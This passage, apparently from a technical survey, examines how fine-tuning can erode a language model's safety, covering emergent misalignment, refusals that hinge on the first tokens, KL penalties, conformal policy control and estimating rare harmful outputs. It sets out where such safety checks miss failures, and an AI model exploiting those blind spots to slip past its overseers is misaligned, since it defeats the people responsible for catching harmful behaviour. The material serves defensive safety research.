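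A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave similar results. Its general rate fell from 40.8% to 5.8% on the legal data and from 35.4% to 2.5% on the medical data. However, after legal training with the penalty, the smaller model still gave misaligned answers more than 20 times as often as before training. Each figure comes from a single run, and a second run of the legal setting gave 3.0% instead of 2.2%.

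Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer a possible reason for the spread. They compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that it shifted in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The shifts were more alike when the two kinds of prompt had produced overlapping activity before fine-tuning. Activity before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the answers to different questions became. If prompts share so much of the network, a restraint on the training prompts may spread to other prompts as the harm does. It would then probably spread least to prompts that the network processes very differently.

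The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues gave the model arithmetic problems in which the operators had changed meaning, so that "+" might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions of this task. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at its starting level of 0% or 1%. But the model still learned to answer questions in Faroese with the penalty. Its accuracy there rose from 0% to 44.6%, slightly higher than without the penalty. A developer therefore cannot tell from a starting score of zero whether a penalty will stop the model from learning a task.

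The protection may not last once the KL penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that broad misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable outcome of training. In that study, a KL penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back. A developer who keeps training on such data would therefore have to keep the penalty on throughout, unless the reference policy already withstands later changes.

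### The first few tokens of a refusal

In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Once a model has begun to refuse, it usually continues, so a small change at the start can determine the whole reply. Suppose the reference policy begins 99.9% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and the fine-tuned policy begins only half of them that way but is otherwise identical. KL(new ‖ ref) on these requests is then 2.8 nats, all at the first token, or about 0.003 nats per token over a 1,000-token reply. A KL penalty computed only on mathematics problems would not measure any of this divergence.

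Latif and colleagues describe several later attempts to make refusals depend less on the opening of a reply. Qi and colleagues extended safety training beyond the first tokens. Another group taught models to produce a special token that retracts a harmful reply they have started. A third method, from 2026, gives different training weights to a model's reasoning and its final answer, because a reasoning model can include harmful instructions in its visible reasoning before refusing in its answer.

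### Measuring drift on chosen prompts

Developers can also control the KL on the prompts they care about, instead of hoping that closeness on the training prompts will carry over. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, do this by selecting training data. The developer supplies a set of reference prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, such as requests that tend to produce toxic replies. The method then looks for the change in weights that most improves the new task while keeping the KL on the reference prompts within a budget. When limits on both the KL and the size of the change restrict the solution, its direction is

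−(F + αI)⁻¹ × gradient of the new task's loss

Here F is the Fisher matrix for the reference prompts, I is the identity matrix, and α is a positive number that depends on the budget. The formula shrinks the change most in directions that strongly affect outputs on the reference prompts. The method then picks the training examples whose combined effect comes closest to this change. Jung and colleagues report that, in tests that included programming and medical questions, the method was competitive with other selection methods on the new task and did less damage to the behaviour they had chosen to protect.

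Choosing better prompts does not remove the blind spots, because the method moves the parameters further in directions that barely change the policy's outputs on the reference prompts. If α is 0.01, the parameters move about 100 times as far, per unit of gradient, in a direction that has no effect on those outputs as in one with a Fisher value of 1. The reference set therefore has to cover the situations where failures matter.

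Rare failures are a problem even when the reference set covers them, because F averages over the reference policy's own replies, so behaviour that the reference almost never shows contributes almost nothing to F. In the two-weight example, moving B by 7 raises compliance with harmful requests from 0.1% to 52%. On a reference set containing only harmful requests, the quadratic formula estimates the KL as 0.02 nats, but the exact KL(ref ‖ new) is 0.73 nats. A developer who uses the formula to set a budget should therefore measure the actual KL after training.

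The similar figures of 96% and 93% in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment suggest that, for common behaviour, the direction of the KL matters less than the choice of prompts. Jung and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both use KL(ref ‖ new), which lets the developer collect the reference's replies once, before training. But this direction reacts less to new failures. In the refusal example above, it is 0.69 nats, a quarter of the value in the usual direction.

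#### Constraining activity or adding data

Penalising changes in a network's internal activity has worked poorly when the penalty treats all changes alike. Kaczér and colleagues penalised the squared distance between the old and new activity in every fifth layer. After training on legal data, 26.8% of the model's general answers were misaligned, no better than without the penalty. They tried penalty weights up to 1, which may have been too small, but the activity measure also predicted forgetting poorly in the digit experiment.

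More specific constraints look more promising. Kaczér and colleagues also tested a method that adds an "evil" direction to the network's activity during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to learn it. This lowered the general rate to 1.0% on legal data and 0.2% on medical data. But in reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy fell from 66% before training to 38% with this method, whereas training without the added direction raised it to 91%. Elcock and colleagues found that the distance between a model's internal activity for harmful and harmless requests changed along with its refusal behaviour (correlation 0.81), so developers could at least monitor that distance during training. Latif and colleagues mention other methods from 2026, including RefusalGuard, which is designed to preserve the internal features involved in safety.

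The best overall method in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison adds ordinary, harmless conversations equal to 5% of the training data. They chose conversations to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and left out refusals because refusals made the trained model less coherent. With the 7-billion-parameter model, misaligned answers to general questions fell to 0.8% after legal training and 1.5% after medical training, and the model could still learn the redefined arithmetic operators. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were 4.0% and 7.9% with 5% added data, and both fell below 0.5% with 50%.

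The added conversations extend training to more kinds of prompt, but they do little to stop the model learning the harmful behaviour in the training data. After medical training with these conversations, the smaller model still gave harmful answers to 52% of new medical questions, compared with 36% under the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues count this as an advantage because they want customers to be able to teach a model unusual behaviour in a narrow field. The KL penalty did better for a developer who wants to preserve the reference policy's safety in that field too, though both rates were far above the original 0.2%.

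## Checking how far a policy may move before it is deployed

The bounds on failure rates cover every policy within some distance of the reference, but a developer about to release a system needs to know how often one particular fine-tuned policy fails. Deploying the policy would show this, but those failures would happen in the real world. However, the developer may already have many records of the reference policy in use, and can test the new policy privately.

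### Reusing the reference policy's records

Because both policies act in the same environment, records of the reference policy also contain information about the new one, which only makes some actions more common and others rarer. For any loss, such as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

average loss under new = average under ref of (new / ref) × loss

This method is called importance weighting. The developer can compute the ratio exactly, since both policies' probabilities for each recorded action are available.

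Suppose an agent makes one change to a company's servers per episode. The reference policy makes a careful change 90% of the time and a hasty one 10% of the time, while the new policy makes each half the time. Hasty changes cause an outage 20% of the time and careful ones never do, but the developer doesn't know these rates. In 1,000 recorded episodes of the reference policy, there are about 20 outages, all after hasty changes. The new policy is five times as likely to make a hasty change, so the developer counts each outage five times and estimates an outage rate of 20 × 5 / 1,000 = 10%. This matches the new policy's true outage rate, and the developer obtained it without running that policy.

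The estimate is less precise than a direct test because it depends on only 20 outages. Its standard error is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for 1,000 trials of the new policy. If the new policy makes a rare failure r times as common, importance weighting needs about r times as many episodes as direct testing for the same precision. When the records contain no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the ratio. If the reference policy fails in one episode per million on average, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 episodes will contain no failures.

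Long episodes make the problem much worse, because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Ten hasty changes in a row have a weight of 5^10, or about 10 million, so a few such episodes can dominate the average. The effective sample size, a common measure of the lost precision, is the number of episodes divided by the average squared weight. That average is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, and here it grows multiplicatively with each step. The next table starts from one million recorded episodes.

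| Changes per episode | Effective sample size if the new policy is hasty 50% of the time | Effective sample size if it is hasty 11% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360,000 | 999,000 |
| 10 | 37 | 989,000 |
| 100 | Less than 1 | 895,000 |
| 1,000 | Less than 1 | 329,000 |
| 10,000 | Less than 1 | 15 |

### Conformal policy control

Using such estimates to choose between policies adds a bias. Suppose a developer estimates the failure rates of 20 candidates and, among those that appear to meet a 5% limit, releases the one furthest from the base policy. If every candidate fails 6% of the time, and the estimates are independent with standard errors of about one percentage point, there is a 97% chance that at least one candidate will appear to meet the limit.

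Prinster and colleagues designed conformal policy control to make this choice with a guarantee. It adjusts a cap on the likelihood ratio, which limits failures and also keeps the importance weights small. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the safe policy, record its situations, actions and losses, and set some of the records aside for calibration.
2. Train a new policy on the remaining records, by any method.
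3. For each possible cap β, define a constrained policy. It gives each action the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the safe policy's, then rescales the results to sum to one.
4. Start with the smallest β and estimate the constrained policy's loss by importance weighting, after adding one imaginary record with the largest possible loss and the largest weight. Raise β until the estimate exceeds the tolerance α, and keep the last value that passed.
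5. In use, draw an action from the new policy and accept it with probability β × safe/new, or 1 if that is smaller. After a rejection, draw again.

The rescaling can raise the final policy's ratio to the safe policy above β. The next table shows the constrained policies for the server agent.

| β | Share of hasty changes | Outage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| 1.67 | 25% | 5.0% |
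| 3 | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 or more | 50% | 10% |

With a tolerance of 5% and 1,000 calibration records, 20 of them outages, the search stops at a β of about 1.57 and the true outage rate is 4.8%. With 100 records, two of them outages, the imaginary record has more weight, so the search stops at a β of about 1.02 and the true outage rate is 3.4%.

The search runs from safe to aggressive because the loss need not rise steadily with β. Stopping at the first value that fails ensures that every more cautious setting has also passed. Prinster and colleagues prove that the resulting policy satisfies

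expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration record is replaced. With α at 5%, B at 1 and ε at 0.01, the limit is 5.95%.

The theorem assumes that the safe policy's expected loss is at most α, that any action possible under one policy is possible under the other, and that situations keep coming from the same distribution. The proof uses exact weights, but these are too slow to compute when the records come from several rounds of training, so the software approximates them. The guarantee holds on average over situations and possible sets of calibration records, so it does not cover each individual user, and an unlucky set of records can produce a policy that exceeds the limit.

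For very rare failures, the method needs about as much data as direct testing. The imaginary failure alone adds about 1/n to the estimate when the policy equals the safe one, so a tolerance of one in a million requires about a million calibration records. If the largest weight is 10, the same tolerance requires about ten million. The last term of the guarantee also matters, because an ε of 0.001 adds 0.1% to the limit, which is a thousand times the tolerance.

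The three main experiments used much looser tolerances:

- **Medical questions:** a related method removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to several thousand questions. The average share of false claims among those that remained stayed at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%, and the method kept at least as many true claims as its rivals. This experiment filtered a model's output and did not constrain a policy.
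- **Choosing training data:** an algorithm started with 48 records from one of three datasets and chose ten more, some of which broke a constraint. Conformal policy control kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended lower than without the control.
- **Designing sequences:** a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, in a simplified version of protein design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon became invalid. Prinster and colleagues could hold this share to a chosen target, and targets somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

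### Earlier methods for improving a policy safely

Thomas and colleagues introduced high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. Their approach also applies importance weighting to old data, but then uses a concentration inequality to bound how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. It returns a new policy only if the data show, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that the policy meets the requirement.

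This guarantee is stronger in one respect, since it limits the chance of releasing a policy that breaks the requirement, whereas conformal policy control limits the average loss. But it requires more caution. In the server example, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest, adds 19 percentage points to the estimated outage rate of 10%, because the weights can be as large as 5. Sharper inequalities reduce this margin. Prinster and colleagues also note that the older approach can only approve or reject a policy, while theirs can make an unsafe policy acceptable by rejecting some of its actions.

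In 2019, Laroche and colleagues published safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method that works state by state. If the data contain too few examples of an action in a state, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the reference policy does. It may redistribute the remaining probability among the actions with enough examples. Suppose the reference chooses A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%, and C has too few examples. The new policy still chooses C 5% of the time and gives the other 95% to whichever of A and B looks better.

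Where data is missing, SPIBB copies the reference policy, whereas the pessimistic imitator asks for help. In each state where SPIBB copies, a rare failure remains as likely as it was under the reference, but the new policy may visit dangerous states more often. The method suits systems with a manageable number of states. The same long text almost never appears twice in a language model's data, so a rule based on exact counts would make the model copy the reference nearly everywhere.

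Other methods react while the system is running. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained one policy to drive fast on a simulated highway and another only to avoid collisions. The system forecast the distance to other cars, adjusted the forecast for recent errors, and switched to the cautious policy when the result looked too risky. In tests at speeds well above those in training, each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. The fast policy lasted 13 seconds on average, and the switching system lasted 35. The theorem behind the system limits the long-run rate of forecasting errors, not of collisions, so it cannot replace testing when a single failure is unacceptable.

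### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

The number of trials limits how low a failure rate direct testing can establish. If a policy fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. This is below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Establishing a rate below one in a million at that confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, as stated earlier, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. At 25,000 tokens per reply, three million trials use 75 billion tokens.

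The automatic judge also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly flags one reply in 10,000, it would raise 300 false alarms in three million trials. If it misses half the real failures, the developer needs twice as many clean trials.

The same formula gives the number of clean trials that a distance limit can replace. Suppose the developer knows that the reference policy fails at most once in a million episodes and that the total KL is 0.01 nats. The event bound then allows a failure rate of up to 0.16%, which the developer could also establish with about 1,900 clean trials of the new policy. A likelihood-ratio cap of 10 is much more useful because it limits the rate to one in 100,000, which would otherwise take 300,000 clean trials to establish.

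### What a measured KL can miss

Developers usually estimate the KL by sampling replies from the new policy and averaging ln(new/ref). This estimate can miss the rare replies that matter most. Suppose one in 10,000 of the new policy's replies is harmful gibberish that training has made e^1,000 times more probable, and the two policies are otherwise almost identical. The true KL is about 0.1 nats. A sample of 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of containing no gibberish, in which case the estimate is almost zero. If the sample contains one such reply, the estimate is about 1 nat, ten times the true value.

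Shah and colleagues call this estimator K1. A popular alternative, K3, averages ref/new − 1 − ln(ref/new) at each token. It has the same expected value and usually varies less, but it would also miss the gibberish. Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position can work better, because it reveals a token whose probability has risen even if the sample never includes that token. But it still covers only the partial texts that appear in the sample.

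In 2025, Tang and Munos, and separately Zhang and colleagues, showed that an estimator with the correct average value can still push the policy in the wrong direction during training. A change in the policy's weights affects the expected KL by changing both each reply's estimate and the probability of sampling that reply. Putting the estimate in the loss function captures only the first effect, and subtracting it from the reward captures only the second. The next table details the four combinations that Shah and colleagues examined.

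| Estimator | Where the software puts it | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average, whatever its coefficient. The average gradient of GRPO's version, in the last row, is that of KL(ref ‖ new) at each token, the direction less sensitive to new failures. KL(new ‖ ref) can therefore appear in a training run's formula and logs while the penalty acts on something else. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, the version with the correct gradient performed better on mathematics and other tasks.

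### Estimating rare failure rates from fewer samples

Importance weighting is much more efficient when the data come from a policy that fails often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) therefore make an unsafe version of the model by adding a "harmful" direction to its activations. They sample replies from this version and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. To keep the weights moderate, they blend the two models' probabilities at each token or switch to the original model after the first few tokens.

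Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of harmful answers, even when it was about one in 10,000, from 500 samples of the unsafe version. An ordinary set of 500 samples would usually contain no harmful answers. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

Such small probabilities are common. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its single most likely reply, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Rewording a request can also change these probabilities. Phi-4's estimated probability of answering one request about belittling people because of their gender rose from 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling, to 0.15% after an ordinary rewording.

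The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length. The method may also give too low a figure if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without the second one. Their method periodically shifts more of its samples to unfinished replies that seem likely to end in the failure. Weighted-ensemble methods in general divide a reply's weight among its copies, so the extra sampling does not inflate the estimate. In tests on safety-related tasks, their method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar adaptive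 search over the model's internal activity, and points out that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability.

#### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer also needs to know about prompts nobody has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test prompt's probability p of producing the failure and extrapolate from the ten highest values. They assume that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a −ln p of 10 and the worst of 1,000 has 8. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is then 8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 5.1, so the worst prompt's failure probability rises from 0.005% among 100 prompts to 0.6% among 100,000.

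They tested this on Claude models with prompts seeking instructions for making dangerous substances. To save computation, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence in most of these tests. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

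These errors are large for a safety limit, but the forecasts can predict failures that a small test would miss. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that future prompts would resemble the test prompts. That assumption would be false if users adapted their prompts to the model.

### Training a reference to withstand later fine-tuning

All these checks take the reference policy as given. In February 2026, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, proposed training the reference so that nearby policies also behave well. This could help when the original developer has no control over later fine-tuning. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), chooses the reference to maximise

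lowest average reward of any new policy with KL(new ‖ ref) ≤ ρ − β × KL(ref ‖ earlier model)

where the limit ρ applies to the average KL over prompts and the reward includes a safety score. The worst new policy within this limit is the tilted policy from KL-penalised training with exp(−reward/λ) in place of exp(reward/β). Substituting it into the objective leaves

−λ × ln( average under ref of exp(−reward/λ) ) − β × KL(ref ‖ earlier model)

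for a fixed λ, which Sabbaghi and colleagues set by hand. A small λ gives more weight to replies with low rewards.

Suppose one policy scores 1 on 99% of replies and 0 on the rest, while another always scores 0.95. Ordinary training ranks the first higher because its average is 0.99. With λ at 0.2, the first term of FRPO's objective gives the first policy only 0.82, so FRPO ranks the second higher. But if the first policy scores 0 only once in a million replies, that term gives it 0.99997, so at this λ the objective hardly discourages very rare failures.

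Sabbaghi and colleagues used FRPO and ordinary GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions or school mathematics. The FRPO models kept higher refusal rates on harmful requests than the GRPO models, and FRPO also did better across 48 combinations of fine-tuning settings for Mistral. After training on mathematics, the FRPO version of Mistral solved 56.2% of the test problems and the GRPO version 55.5%, so the FRPO version's higher refusal rate was not simply a result of learning less.

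The method also protected abilities unrelated to safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then on programming, with these results.

| First training method | Mathematics before programming | Mathematics after | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

These gains don't guarantee that rare failures will stay rare. The objective limits the KL of whole replies, but Sabbaghi and colleagues used a KL per token of up to 0.3 nats to help choose λ, and beyond that level their fine-tuned models stopped being helpful. Over a reply of 100 tokens, 0.3 nats per token adds up to 30 nats, which is enough to turn a failure that occurs once in ten trillion of the reference's replies into a certainty.
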